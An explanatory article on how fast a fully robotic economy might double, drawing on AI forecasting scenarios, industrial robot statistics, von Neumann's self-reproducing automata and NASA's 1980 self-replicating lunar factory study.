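# How fast could robot factories copy themselves? Self-replicating machines, biological doubling times and the growth rate of a robot economy

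## What the doubling time of a robot economy measures

A robot economy is a hypothetical economy whose mines, power plants, factories and robots run and expand without human labour. Because machines would build all the new machines, it could grow without a growing workforce. Forecasters describe its growth rate by its doubling time, the time the whole system takes to double in size. Nobody has built such an economy, so estimates draw on the mathematical theory of self-reproducing machines, which John von Neumann began in the 1940s; engineering designs for factories that copy themselves; economic data on how quickly equipment produces output equal to its own value; and the speed at which cells and insects multiply.

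The people interested in the doubling time are mostly those who forecast the effects of advanced AI. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, gives one reason: if factories can multiply quickly, a country that leads in AI and robotics could soon gain a decisive economic and military advantage over the rest of the world.

### From national economies to algae

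Published guesses of the doubling time range from decades to hours, and one passage in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole range. *AI 2027* is a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, published on 3 April 2025. In one of its two endings, AI systems direct construction in special economic zones where governments have waived red tape, and in 2028 most of the zones' new manufacturing capacity is used to build more capacity. *AI 2027* uses reference points to guess how fast this capacity could grow.

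The modern economy doubles every twenty years or so, and China's economy at its fastest doubled in less than ten. A car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars in under a year, so perhaps a fully robotic economy under superintelligent management could reproduce itself in that time. Plants and insects sometimes double in weeks, and very refined machines might eventually do the same. Bacteria double in hours. The most extreme scenario is an artificial alga that would double twice a day, spread across the oceans and feed floating factories.

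Kokotajlo and colleagues had no weight for Tesla's Shanghai car factory, so they estimated it from the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. The factory has 4.5 million square feet, so at the same weight per square foot it would weigh about 590,000 tons. The true figure is probably smaller, because a skyscraper needs stronger supports than a low factory. The factory makes 750,000 vehicles a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. On these numbers, it produces its own weight in vehicles about every five months.

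The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out most of what a self-copying economy would have to copy. The plant makes cars, which can't build another car factory. All 1.5 million tons also arrived as metal, glass, battery cells and parts from other plants, and the calculation doesn't count the weight of those plants. If the steelworks, mines and suppliers behind the plant weighed four times as much as the plant itself, the same output would take about two years to match the weight of the whole supply chain, including the plant, even if every ton of it were useful machinery.

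The biological comparisons are even weaker evidence about the near future, and the authors present them that way, writing "perhaps eventually" and assuming that raw materials do not run out. Insects show that matter can organise a copy of itself in weeks. This is evidence about what might eventually be possible, but not about what a robot factory could do with the motors and machine tools on sale today.

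### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when its increase at every moment is a fixed proportion of its current size. If that proportion is g per year, a quantity that starts at X₀ reaches X₀ · e^(gt) after t years. It has doubled when e^(gT) = 2, which gives

T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.69 / g.

Most of the argument over present technology concerns three growth rates: 0.03 per year, which is close to the growth rate of the world economy; 0.7 per year, which corresponds to doubling in a year; and 1.4 per year, which corresponds to doubling in half a year.

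| Growth rate g (per year) | Doubling time | Growth over one year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 23 years | 1.03 times | 1.35 times |
| 0.7 | 1 year | 2 times | about 1,100 times |
| 1.4 | 6 months | 4 times | about 1.2 million times |

The last column shows why it is worth arguing over a factor of two in g, and why a rate of 1.4 is unlikely to persist for ten years.

The rate g compounds continuously, whereas statistical offices report r, the increase from one year to the next. The two are related by g = ln(1 + r). Confusing them matters little at 3%, where the doubling time is 23.1 years if the rate is g and 23.4 years if it is r. At 70% the difference is larger, because the economy doubles in about one year if the rate is g and in 1.3 years if it is r.

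Kokotajlo and colleagues measure growth speeds in orders of magnitude relative to an economy that doubles every twenty years. One order of magnitude faster means doubling in two years, two orders means 0.2 years, and the algae economy is about four orders faster. In their scenario, growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, giving a doubling time of seven or eight months. This agrees with the scenario's text, in which the zones would double in about a year if they were truly autonomous, but double faster because they trade with the human economy around them.

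The formula doesn't account for running out of space or resources. Starting from one cell a hundredth of a millimetre across and doubling twice a day, the alga would cover the world's oceans after about 82 doublings. That takes 41 days, well within the scenario's two months. Half a day later, the population would need twice that area. A doubling time therefore describes growth between a start and a limit, but doesn't determine either one.

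### Today's baselines

*Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (International Federation of Robotics, 2025) cites OECD and IMF forecasts that the world economy will grow by 2.9% to 3.1% a year in 2025 and 2026. At those rates, world output would double in 23 or 24 years. The twenty-year doubling time in *AI 2027* would require 3.5% annual growth, so it is a reasonable round figure but slightly too short.

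As a baseline for robots, Forethought states that the most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years. Industry statistics support this for 2017 to 2023. The International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Industrial Robots* (2019) reports that factories had 2.44 million industrial robots in operation in 2018, 15% more than the year before, which puts the 2017 stock at about 2.12 million. The federation's *Record of 4 Million Robots Working in Factories Worldwide* gives a 2023 stock of 4.28 million, almost exactly twice the 2017 figure.

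Annual growth in the robot stock has slowed from 15% in 2018 to 9% in 2025. The newest count, from the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), is 5 million robots in 2025. This is slightly more than double the stock of seven years earlier, so the latest doubling took a little under seven years. At 9% a year, the stock would take about eight years to double again, compared with about five at the 2018 rate.

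Neither baseline measures how fast machines can make machines. People build today's industrial robots, in factories that people run, and they build as many as customers will buy. A six-year doubling reflects demand from carmakers and electronics firms, and a robot maker with more orders could have expanded faster. The baselines do show how large a change the forecasts involve. A one-year doubling would be six to eight times faster than the growth of the robot stock and more than twenty times faster than that of the world economy.

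### Number, mass, value and output

Robot statistics give quite different doubling times depending on whether one counts the stock of robots, yearly installations or the dollar value of those installations. Between 2018 and 2025 the stock doubled. Yearly installations rose from 422,000 to just over 600,000, a pace at which they would double in about fourteen years. Their value hardly changed. It was $16.5 billion in 2018, and in January 2026 the International Federation of Robotics, in *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026*, announced an all-time high of $16.7 billion. Installations grew faster than their value because the average price fell. A robot cost about $39,000 on average in 2018, and since factories have installed more than 500,000 a year from 2021 on, the average price behind the newer figure cannot be much above $33,000.

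The gap between the stock and the yearly installations has another cause. A stock grows by what comes in, less what wears out:

growth rate of the stock = (yearly additions / stock) − share retired each year.

In 2018 new robots amounted to about 20% of the stock at the start of the year, and the stock grew by 15%, so about 5% dropped out of use. (The Federation calculates the stock rather than counting individual robots, so the 5% partly reflects its assumptions about service life.) Installations grew by 19% a year between 2013 and 2018, then levelled off. The stock kept growing because each year's installations still far exceeded retirements, but its growth rate gradually fell, so the slowdown was visible later in the stock than in installations.

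Retirement matters much less at the growth rates under discussion for a robot economy than at today's. Retiring 5% a year lengthens the doubling time only from about 12 months to 13 if the gross growth rate is 0.7 a year. The same retirement rate reduces a gross rate of 0.08 to 0.03, the growth rate of the present world economy.

Mass and output can also grow at different rates. A factory that switches from heavy welding arms to robots a tenth of the weight can make ten times as many from the same amount of metal. Output can even rise without new machines. Forethought estimates that AI systems that only direct human workers might raise physical production about tenfold, or more than three doublings, through better instruction, better-run firms and a shift of office staff into manual work.

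If every part of an economy expands in the same proportion, at constant prices and with an unchanging design, then the number of machines, their mass, their value and their yearly output all double in the same time. Economists call this balanced growth, and only then does a robot economy have a single doubling time. Otherwise, the safest measure is how long the system takes to produce a second copy of everything it needs to go on producing. The number of robots alone is a poor measure, because a thousand extra robots add no output if there is no extra electricity to run them.

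Some published estimates mix the number of machines with their dollar value. Forethought defines the robot doubling time by the number of robots and other physical actuators in the world, but reaches its tentative figure of about a year by comparing the value of factories with the value of their output, and the value of robots with their wages. Dollar values can stand in for numbers while the price of a machine stays fixed. Once prices fall with experience, the substitution needs more care because the number of robots grows faster than their total value.

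### What copies itself

Forethought expects replication to come from a set of factories that can together produce everything in the set, with each factory making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. It thinks individual robots are unlikely to copy themselves. An ordinary robot arm contains gears, bearings, motors, wiring and computer chips, and the equipment that makes chips has almost nothing in common with the equipment that cuts gears. A single robot would have to carry all of this equipment to make its own parts, which would make it enormous.

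Spreading the work over many plants can also speed up production. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that an insect has to be a self-contained organism, whereas an economy can use specialised vehicles and factories that ship materials back and forth. A gear plant, for example, can run one process all day at high volume. But a network has to move goods and hold stocks, and its slowest essential member can hold up the rest. A bacterium largely avoids these burdens because it is small.

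The slowest-growing part of the network sets its long-run growth rate. If robot plants can double every six months but power stations only every four years, the robots can multiply for a while on spare electricity. Once that runs out, additional robots stand idle, and useful growth slows to the pace of the power stations unless effort shifts to building power stations faster.

Outside supplies can hide this limit for a long time. In *AI 2027*, the zones grow faster than their own machinery would allow because they can buy from the human economy. A doubling time measured at that stage would be accurate, but only for an economy with a very large outside supplier. Anyone who claims that a robot economy doubles in a year therefore has to say what it makes for itself and what it buys.

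### The rate, the start and the limit

Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their task to that of steam engine inventors asked to predict how long a modern car factory would take to make its own weight in cars, and how long it would be before such a factory existed. A good answer to one question is little help with the other. Forecasts of a robot economy involve both, along with the question of how fast replication could ever become.

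The steady rate with present technology is the easiest to estimate. It is the rate at which a complete set of today's machines, using today's production methods, could expand if AI did the human work and the output went back into growth. Factory accounts and industry statistics provide direct evidence for it. The time needed to get started depends on how soon robots can do the physical work, how quickly existing car and electronics plants can convert, and how long the first mines, chip plants and power stations take to build. The eventual limit depends on physics and on designs that nobody has yet produced, and the main evidence for it is the doubling times of living things. T would fall as the economy moved from the present rate towards the limit. Forethought treats this acceleration separately, because robots that became twice as easy to make would double the growth rate.

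How much each of these matters depends on the others. For a constant doubling time T and a start-up period L, growth by a factor of F takes

L + T · log₂ F.

A robot economy that starts at a thousandth the size of present world industry needs ten doublings to match it. If the first complete set of factories takes five years to build and the doubling time T is one year, the total is fifteen years. Cutting T to six months saves five years. If T is two weeks, the ten doublings take less than five months. Halving T again would save ten weeks, and nearly all of the remaining time would be the five years spent building the first set.

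## Von Neumann's proof that a machine can build a copy of itself

A robot economy can keep doubling only if machines can build machines as capable as themselves. If each generation were slightly simpler than the last, growth would eventually stop, however quickly the factories worked. Von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician, lectured on this problem at the University of Illinois in December 1949. He died in 1957 before finishing the work, and his colleague Arthur Burks edited and completed it for publication.

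In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann (1966) started from two beliefs that seem obvious but contradict each other. One is that a machine should be more complicated than anything it builds, as machine tools are, because it must contain a full plan of the product as well as the means to carry out the plan. The other is that living things have offspring as complicated as themselves and, over many generations, have become far more complicated than their ancestors.

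NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a summer study, describes a related objection. To copy itself, a machine needs a description of itself. If the description is part of the machine, it must include a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann could quantify the difficulty in his later, more exact model, where a machine occupies a block of square cells. Describing a block of n cells one by one takes at least 2n + 12 cells, so the description can't fit inside the block.

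### A machine in a store of parts

Burks named von Neumann's first model the kinematic model, because it deals with movement and contact but not force or energy. A machine floats among an unlimited supply of loose parts, picks up the ones it needs and joins them. In talks in June 1948, von Neumann described eight kinds of part. Four handle signals. The others are a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts, a device that welds parts together and a device that cuts them apart. The machine identifies a part by testing it. A part that passes on a signal, for example, can't be a girder.

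A bad choice of parts can make the problem trivial or hopeless. In NASA's example of a trivial case, a robot copies itself just by inserting a fuse into a second, otherwise finished robot. At the other extreme, a designer who had to place every atom would get stuck on problems of physics and chemistry before reaching the question of how to organise a machine. Von Neumann chose parts between these extremes and admitted that only common sense could justify the choice.

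### The constructor, the copier and the controller

Von Neumann divided the work among three machines:

- The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine X and builds X from the loose parts. The description, φ(X), is a chain of girders on which a side piece stands for one and the absence of a side piece for zero.
- The copier, B, duplicates any such chain.
- The controller, C, first sets B to work and then A. It then attaches a description to the new machine and cuts the two loose.

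A is a universal constructor, which means that it can build any machine in its repertoire if it has a description and enough parts.

None of the three can reproduce alone. But X can be any machine that can be built from the available parts, including A, B and C together. If the combined machine starts with the description φ(A + B + C), it builds a second A + B + C and gives it a copy of the description. The argument isn't circular, because von Neumann designed A, B and C to work for any X, and afterwards chose an X that included them.

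In the 1949 version, B uses up the original description as it makes copies, and A uses up one copy as it builds. The number of machines that can reproduce therefore depends on how many copies B makes.

| Stage | If B makes two copies | If B makes three copies |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 machine, 1 description | 1 machine, 1 description |
| After copying | 1 machine, 2 descriptions | 1 machine, 3 descriptions |
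| After building | 2 machines, 1 description | 2 machines, 2 descriptions |
| End | Only the new machine can reproduce | Both machines can reproduce |

With two copies of the description, the parent has none left and can't reproduce again, so each generation adds just one machine to the total. With three copies, the number of machines doubles each generation. Exponential growth therefore requires the parent to remain able to reproduce after making a perfect copy of itself.

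The argument doesn't require A to be a single machine. In the network of factories that Forethought expects, A would be all the plants together, B a computer that copies design files, and C the system that schedules the work. The network could also make goods. Von Neumann showed this by adding to the description a further machine, D, which can be anything the constructor can build. Each new machine then comes with a D.

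### Why the machine uses its description twice

Von Neumann avoided the infinite regress by using the description in two ways. A follows it as instructions, while B copies it as a string of marks without interpreting it. The description covers A, B and C but not itself, so it doesn't need to contain a second description. The new machine still receives one because B copies the whole description. B has a fixed size but can copy a description of any length, including that of its own machine, just as a photocopier can copy its own blueprint.

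Von Neumann also explained why B doesn't copy the machine directly. B would have to probe each part to identify it, and the probing could activate the machine and change it. A description doesn't change while B reads it. NASA reports that Richard Laing found ways around this problem in papers from the 1970s, with schemes in which one machine inspects a second, inactive machine and builds a duplicate from what it finds. A complete stored description is therefore sufficient for self-copying, but not necessary.

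Living cells also use their description twice. They read DNA, by way of RNA, to make proteins, including those that build the cell, and they copy the DNA so that each daughter cell has a set. Von Neumann gave his lectures more than three years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA. The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* quote the biologist Sydney Brenner's point that the genetic code contains only a description of the "executive function, not the function itself". A complete set of factory designs is likewise useless without machinery to carry them out.

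### The cellular model

The kinematic model was only a sketch, and NASA suggests it might not have convinced a determined sceptic. The mathematician Stanisław Ulam proposed using a grid instead. In von Neumann's cellular model, space is an endless sheet of square cells, each in one of 29 states. All the cells change together in discrete steps, and a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its four neighbours. One state is blank. Most of the others carry signals, some of which can turn a blank cell into a working one or make a working cell blank again.

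A machine in this model is a pattern of cells. To build another, it extends an arm into blank space and sets the cells there one at a time. It builds the new machine in an inactive state and then sends a signal to start it. Von Neumann could reason about this model with mathematical rigour, and he showed that a universal constructor could make any inactive pattern. Burks worked out how to finish the parts of the design that von Neumann left incomplete.

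The finished machine was much too large for the computers of the time. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early work on self-reproducing machines, cites a 1955 estimate of about 200,000 cells for the machine and its description. Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili produced the first working version in 1994. Pesavento explains in *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* that they added three states to the original 29 so that signals could cross without interfering, which made the machine smaller. In a demonstration with a short description, the constructor ran for 449,127 steps, spending 62% of them measuring and copying the description and 28% building.

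Golly, a program for simulating cellular automata, includes complete self-copying machines for the 29-state and 32-state rules. William Buckley published one for the original 29 states in 2008, and in 2012 he and Adam Goucher produced a much faster one for 32 states.

| Machine | States | Cells in the machine | Cells in the description | Steps per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesavento and Nobili, 1995 | 32 | 6,329 | 145,315 | 63 billion |
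| Buckley, 2008 | 29 | 18,589 | 294,844 | 261 billion |
| Goucher and Buckley, 2012 | 32 | 3,957 | 8,920 | 180 million |

At 1,000 steps a second, the 1995 machine would need two years to make its first copy, and its designers had not seen it reproduce when they published it. In 2008, programmers enabled Golly to reuse earlier results when simulating these rules, and an ordinary computer can now run the same machine's whole copying process in a few minutes. Time in von Neumann's model is measured in steps, which have no fixed length in seconds. The number of steps depends heavily on the design, and the 2012 machine needs about 1/350 as many as the 1995 one.

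The 1995 machine can make only one copy, so its numbers grow by one machine at a time. Some later designs can reproduce repeatedly, but they can't keep doubling at a steady rate. A change spreads across the grid by at most one cell per step, so the area a colony can fill grows no faster than the square of the time. Steady doubling would eventually need more area than that.

### The complexity threshold

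Von Neumann concluded that both of his opening beliefs were true, but of machines of different sizes. Below a certain number of parts, a machine can only build things simpler than itself. Above that number, it can build machines as complex as itself or more complex, and he thought the process could then become "explosive". By complexity he meant the difficulty of the tasks a machine can do, but he had no exact measure of this, so he counted parts. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts for machines made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part, but admitted he had no good estimate.

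Later machines in the grid are far smaller than that. The 2012 machine and its description together have about 12,900 cells. This suggests that the threshold depends heavily on the choice of parts, but it doesn't disprove von Neumann's guess, because a cell is not equivalent to a girder or a muscle.

Even smaller patterns can copy themselves if they don't have to build anything else. Pesavento credits Christopher Langton with showing that self-reproduction doesn't require a universal constructor. Langton's 1984 loop has 86 cells and copies itself in 151 steps. John Byl's 1989 loop has 12 cells and takes 25 steps. These loops are weak evidence against the threshold, because von Neumann was interested in machines that could produce more complex ones. He excluded growing crystals for a similar reason, since they multiply but don't pass on changes that could lead to anything new.

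In a robot economy, the threshold would be the smallest set of machines that can rebuild the whole set. Present-day industry, counting its workers, is above it, because mines, factories and people together already produce all the equipment they use. Von Neumann's argument doesn't rule out a set of machines without workers being above it too. But the argument doesn't determine how large that set would need to be, because the size depends on which parts come ready-made.

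### What the proof leaves out

Von Neumann claimed only that self-copying machines were possible, not that his designs were the smallest or most efficient. His result answers the objection that self-copying is logically impossible, but it doesn't provide a doubling time. He derived a growth rate in a separate model of economic growth, which starts from methods of production instead of a machine's design.

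He also left out much of the physical world. He ignored fuel and energy in his first design, and planned to consider adding a battery later. *From Idea to Reality* points out that the machine also cannot maintain itself, so damage from outside could easily disable it. Von Neumann assumed finished parts instead of explaining how they are made up. He admitted that this had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and that it might be the more important half.

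For an economy, the proof's most serious omission is how the parts are made. A robot that assembles motors, bearings and chips depends on whoever makes them. NASA discusses this as a problem of closure, the degree to which a system can supply everything needed to copy itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a NASA plan in which robots would first assemble ready-made sections and eventually build the machines that make the parts.

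### From parts per minute to a doubling time

Calculating a rate in real time requires an assumed working speed. Suppose a machine has 10,000 parts and one arm, which adds a part every minute without stopping. All the parts are ready-made and within reach, and the description is a computer file that takes almost no time to copy. The arm needs 10,000 minutes, or just under seven days, to build a second machine. If every machine then builds one copy at a time, the number of machines doubles about every seven days.

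Extra arms speed up the work, but each new machine needs the same extra arms. Suppose that an arm has 1,000 parts and the rest of the machine has 9,000. With k arms working at once, the time in minutes is

T = (9,000 + 1,000k) / k = 9,000/k + 1,000.

| Arms | Parts in each copy | Copying time if the extra arms were free | Actual copying time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 6.9 days | 6.9 days |
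| 2 | 11,000 | 3.5 days | 3.8 days |
| 10 | 19,000 | 17 hours | 32 hours |
| 100 | 109,000 | 1.7 hours | 18 hours |

As the number of arms rises, the time falls toward a minimum of 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, which is how long one arm takes to build another. If an arm accounted for 5,000 of the original 10,000 parts, the minimum would be 3.5 days, so adding arms could at most halve the original seven days. Real arms would also get in one another's way, and some parts have to go in before others.

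Sharing the work between machines also speeds up replication. If 100 one-arm machines each build their own copy, they all finish after seven days. If they instead work together on one copy at a time, they finish the first in about 100 minutes, and it can immediately help build the second. The group then grows from 100 to 200 in about 4.8 days. This is roughly ln 2, or 0.69, times the seven days one machine needs alone, because new machines start contributing almost continuously.

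Assuming that ready-made parts are within reach has a much larger effect. In NASA's account of the kinematic model, the machine picks up loose parts one at a time and throws back the wrong ones. With eight kinds of part in equal numbers, the original one-arm machine would need eight tries on average to find the right one. If each try took a minute, a copy would take eight weeks instead of seven days. If the parts were stored in order but the machine had to make them, at an hour of machine time each plus the minute for assembly, a copy would take about 14 months. This excludes the time needed to copy the tools that make the parts.

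## NASA's 1980 design for a self-replicating lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a small team working for NASA tried to design a factory that could copy itself using only lunar soil and sunlight, whereas von Neumann's machine had an unlimited supply of finished parts. The factory would refine metals, make parts, electronics and solar cells, and assemble them into a second factory. The design has a copying time of one year, and the team published enough figures to check it.

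### The summer study at Santa Clara

NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education held the study at the University of Santa Clara in California from 23 June to 29 August 1980. According to Freitas and Merkle, 65 scientists, engineers, professors and NASA staff put in about 10,000 hours of work, at a cost of less than $1 million. Their general task was to find uses for artificial intelligence and robots in space missions.

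The organisers had planned to avoid fully self-replicating machines, which they thought too controversial. In the third week NASA's head, Robert Frosch, joined the discussions and insisted that somebody look at them. Rodger Cliff, Robert Freitas, Richard Laing and Georg von Tiesenhausen then left the group on space manufacturing and formed their own.

Frosch had been promoting the idea since a workshop at Woods Hole in June 1979. Participants calculated that 100 tons of ordinary machinery on the Moon would take 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells, but less than 20 years if the machinery could copy itself. In a speech that September, Frosch said that 100 tons of self-copying machines could grow in 20 years into an industry able to make 20 billion pounds of aluminium a year. If each ton of machinery made a ton of product a year, the industry would have to double about every 1.2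 years to reach that output. People were therefore already discussing 100 tons of machinery and a copying time of roughly a year before anyone had drawn up a list of equipment.

According to NASA, the new team set out to identify everything a factory must do to copy itself, and the technology for doing it. The team also wanted to find out whether the Moon's raw materials and known industrial processes could support all of those functions.

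### From lunar soil to finished machines

*Feasibility*, the engineering section of the study, describes the team's main design, a factory that grows outward from a seed. The seed weighs 100 tons, roughly the cargo of four Apollo missions, and unfolds into a disc 120 metres across.

Mining robots, which resemble front loaders, dig a ring-shaped pit around the disc. They carry the soil to the factory and later return the waste to the pit. Five paving robots melt soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs, so that the factory can expand over the filled ground.

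Inside, the chemical plant treats the soil with hydrofluoric acid. Silicon leaves as a gas, and aluminium, calcium, iron, magnesium and titanium remain as fluoride salts. Further steps separate the salts, and sodium turns them into pure metals.

A casting robot then makes plaster moulds from small stored patterns, or carves the shape if it has no pattern. Molten aluminium fills most of the moulds. A laser finishes the roughly one-tenth of parts that need closer machining. Other equipment deposits aluminium vapour as thin sheet, which the factory uses in solar cells or slices into wire. The factory also draws melted basalt into thread for insulation. The appendix *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* counts about 300 manufacturing techniques in wide use and argues that casting, vapour deposition, thread drawing and laser machining would probably be enough for the seed.

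Robots assemble the parts into machines, and mobile robots install the machines at the factory's edge. A roof of solar cells three or four metres above the floor powers everything, and a central computer controls the work.

| Subsystem | Mass (tons) | Power (kilowatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation beacons | 1 | not given |
| Paving robots | 12 | up to 10 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | up to 10 |
| Chemical processing | 15–76 | 380–11,000 |
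| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20 | 0.3–345 |
| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | 6–7 | 56–76 |
| Central computer | 2.2 | 37 |
| Solar roof | 22 | supplies the rest |
| Total | 63–146 | 470–11,500 |

The team took 100 tons and 1,700 kilowatts as its working values. The 100 tons excludes the machinery for making electronics, which weighs 3 tons in the team's main table and 7 tons in the appendix on parts. With either figure, the chemical plant is the largest and least certain item.

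The computer needs about 16 billion bits to run the factory, and a full description of the seed and its site takes 272 billion bits (34 gigabytes). Storing that much data was a serious requirement in 1980, but it now fits on a memory card. The team could only estimate the size of the programs that would make a robot repair a jammed machine.

### Where the one-year copying time comes from

The team assumed the one-year figure rather than deriving it, and called it a "strawman", meaning a trial value for others to criticise. The seed's mass was also a trial value. Freitas had earlier argued for a 433-ton seed to travel on an interstellar probe, and other engineers had proposed partly self-copying lunar factories of 15 to 107 tons. The team settled on 100 tons, then worked out how much equipment the factory would need to produce that mass in one year.

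The chemical plant shows how this works. In *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, the team assumed that the factory must process 40 kilograms of soil to obtain each kilogram of useful material. A 100-ton copy therefore requires 4,000 tons of soil. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the plant has to process

4,000,000 kg / 31,500,000 s ≈ 0.127 kg per second.

Earlier designs for space factories needed between 140,000 and 600,000 kilograms of chemical plant to process one kilogram per second. At 0.127 kilograms per second, the plant would weigh 18 to 76 tons, close to the range in the table. If the team had chosen six months instead, the plant would have weighed 36 to 152 tons and could have outweighed the seed by itself.

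The useful result is a comparison between the two trial values. A 100-ton seed can copy itself in a year only if the equipment that makes 100 tons a year weighs no more than 100 tons. The team's own estimates put that equipment at 63 to 146 tons. If the factory can grow or shrink without changing its proportions, then

copying time = mass of the equipment / yearly output,

which comes to between 7.6 and 17.5 months. One year is near the middle of the range, so the target was reasonable, but the estimates can't confirm it more closely than that.

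The upper end of the range is also too low, because the solar roof weighs 22 tons whether the factory uses 470 kilowatts or 11,500. The roof is a disc 120 metres across, with an area of about 11,300 square metres. It could realistically supply 1,700 kilowatts, which requires converting about 11% of the sunlight falling on it, but supplying 11,500 would require converting 75%, which no solar cell can do. A large enough roof would weigh about 150 tons at the same mass per kilowatt, raising the seed to about 270 tons and the copying time to 2.7 years. The team thought the lower power figures more likely, because its acid process needs less energy than methods that melt the soil.

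A more general weakness is that most of the productivity figures come from other paper designs for factories in space. For the parts fabrication equipment, the lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of about 150. The lowest comes from a rule of thumb for heavy industry with human workers, so it leaves out the robots that would have to replace them.

The estimate that the seed needs only one casting robot depends on an assumed speed. The team assumed that an average part weighs 0.1 kilograms, so the seed has a million parts. The robot makes moulds for 100 parts at a time, so it must complete 10,000 batches a year. That leaves 52 minutes for each batch, or about half a minute per part. If each part took five minutes, the seed would need ten casting robots, and so would every copy. The team had better evidence for close machining. A machine tool already used in industry carried out 174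 operations in 43 minutes, and at that speed one such tool could do the seed's two million operations in 0.94 years.

These times are in working years. In the team's growth table, one working year takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the two-week lunar night. The factory would therefore take two calendar years to copy itself, and the range implied by the equipment masses is about 15 months to three years. A similar factory on Earth with power day and night would avoid this delay but face others.

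### Closure of matter, energy and information

The team divided closure, a factory's ability to meet its own needs, into three kinds. Matter closure means the factory can obtain and shape matter in every way its construction requires. Energy closure means it can produce enough energy, in a usable form. Information closure means it can direct every process itself. A factory that people operated remotely from Earth could have the first two but would have only partial information closure.

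Each kind of closure also has three requirements. Qualitative closure means the factory can make every kind of thing it contains, quantitative closure means it can make enough of each, and throughput closure means it can make them fast enough. Suppose a factory contains 10,000 bearings and can make every type, but has only enough chromium for 4,000. It has qualitative closure for bearings but not quantitative closure. If it has enough chromium but its one grinding machine finishes only 1,000 bearings a year, it lacks throughput closure for copying itself in a year.

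Designers reach closure by repeatedly filling gaps. The machine that grinds bearings needs a motor, the motor needs a winding machine, and the winding machine needs parts of its own. Suppose that the first design has 1,000 kinds of part, and that making each kind adds q new kinds on average, each of which adds q more. The final number of kinds is

1,000 × (1 + q + q² + ...) = 1,000 / (1 − q),

provided that q is below one. This gives 2,000 kinds of part if q is 0.5 and 10,000 if q is 0.9. If q is one or more, the list never ends.

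Von Tiesenhausen and his NASA colleague Wesley Darbro argued that the list must end. Existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part, and a finite number of operations can make those parts, so a finite set of machines can make every machine. The argument is correct but weak, because the finite set could be as large as all of present industry. In their account of the design, Freitas and Zachary (1981) acknowledged that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

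### How much the Moon could supply

Freitas estimated materials closure by comparing the elements in a factory with those in lunar soil. For an element n, the soil needed per kilogram of factory is

Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ),

where Oₙ is the element's share of the factory's mass, Iₙ its share of the soil, and Eₙ the fraction that the plant manages to extract, which Freitas took to be 0.93. Lunar soil contains about 14 parts per million of copper. If copper made up 1% of the factory, the plant would have to process about 750 kilograms of soil for every kilogram of factory. One batch of soil can yield several elements in turn, so the scarcest element, relative to the amount needed, sets the total for the whole factory.

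Freitas and Zachary compared three lists of elements. The first was based on the materials that American industry used in the 1970s. The second was based on "demandite", an imaginary substance that represents average American consumption of nonfuel minerals. The third included only the elements that the team thought the lunar factory needed.

The amount of soil needed also sets a minimum copying time. Even if the whole factory were chemical plant, it could not copy itself faster than it could process the soil needed to make its own mass. The last column of the table gives this minimum, based on the productivity figures above of 140,000 to 600,000 kilograms of plant per kilogram of soil processed per second.

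| List of elements | Number of elements | Soil per kg of factory, for full closure | Shortest copying time (working years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American industry | 84 | 2,984 kg | 13–57 |
| Demandite | 28 | 1,631 kg | 7–31 |
| Lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg | 0.2–0.9 |

The one-year target therefore depends on building the factory from only 18 elements. The team reached the same conclusion in its appendix on chemical processing, where it estimated that a factory extracting all 84 elements would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself. Today's machines use many of the elements the design leaves out, so the factory would need new parts, such as aluminium wiring instead of copper.

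Closure of more than 90% is much easier. On all three lists it takes only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory, because a few common elements make up most of the mass. Freitas and Zachary concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95% and bring the remaining 5 to 10% from Earth. Engineers call such imports "vitamins" because they are essential in small amounts.

Measuring closure by mass can make a factory look more self-sufficient than it is. A factory that processed 40 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product would obtain only about 5% of the copper in the example above, leaving almost no wire for its motors. Its closure would still exceed 99%, because copper was only 1% of the mass.

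Hydrogen was the team's tightest constraint. The plant processes 40 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory, which yields 200 kilograms of hydrogen for each copy if the plant extracts every atom. Water, ammonia, acids and other chemicals require 190 kilograms, and the other 10 are an allowance for leaks. At Freitas's extraction rate of 93%, the plant would obtain 186 kilograms, too little even without leaks. Processing 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory would raise the yield to about 209. The team also considered a slower copying time, soils richer in hydrogen, and small deliveries from Earth.

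To argue for parts closure, the team listed common kinds of part, such as bolts, shafts, gaskets and pipes, and argued that its four processes could make them. It didn't calculate a percentage. A proper test would list every screw, spring and valve in the seed and show that the factory could make each one in the right number, which the team expected to take tens of thousands of hours even for a simple system. The team's argument is plausible for a bolt, but it doesn't show that a factory working with plaster moulds and a laser can make its own computer chips. For chips, the team relied on separate work by Zachary.

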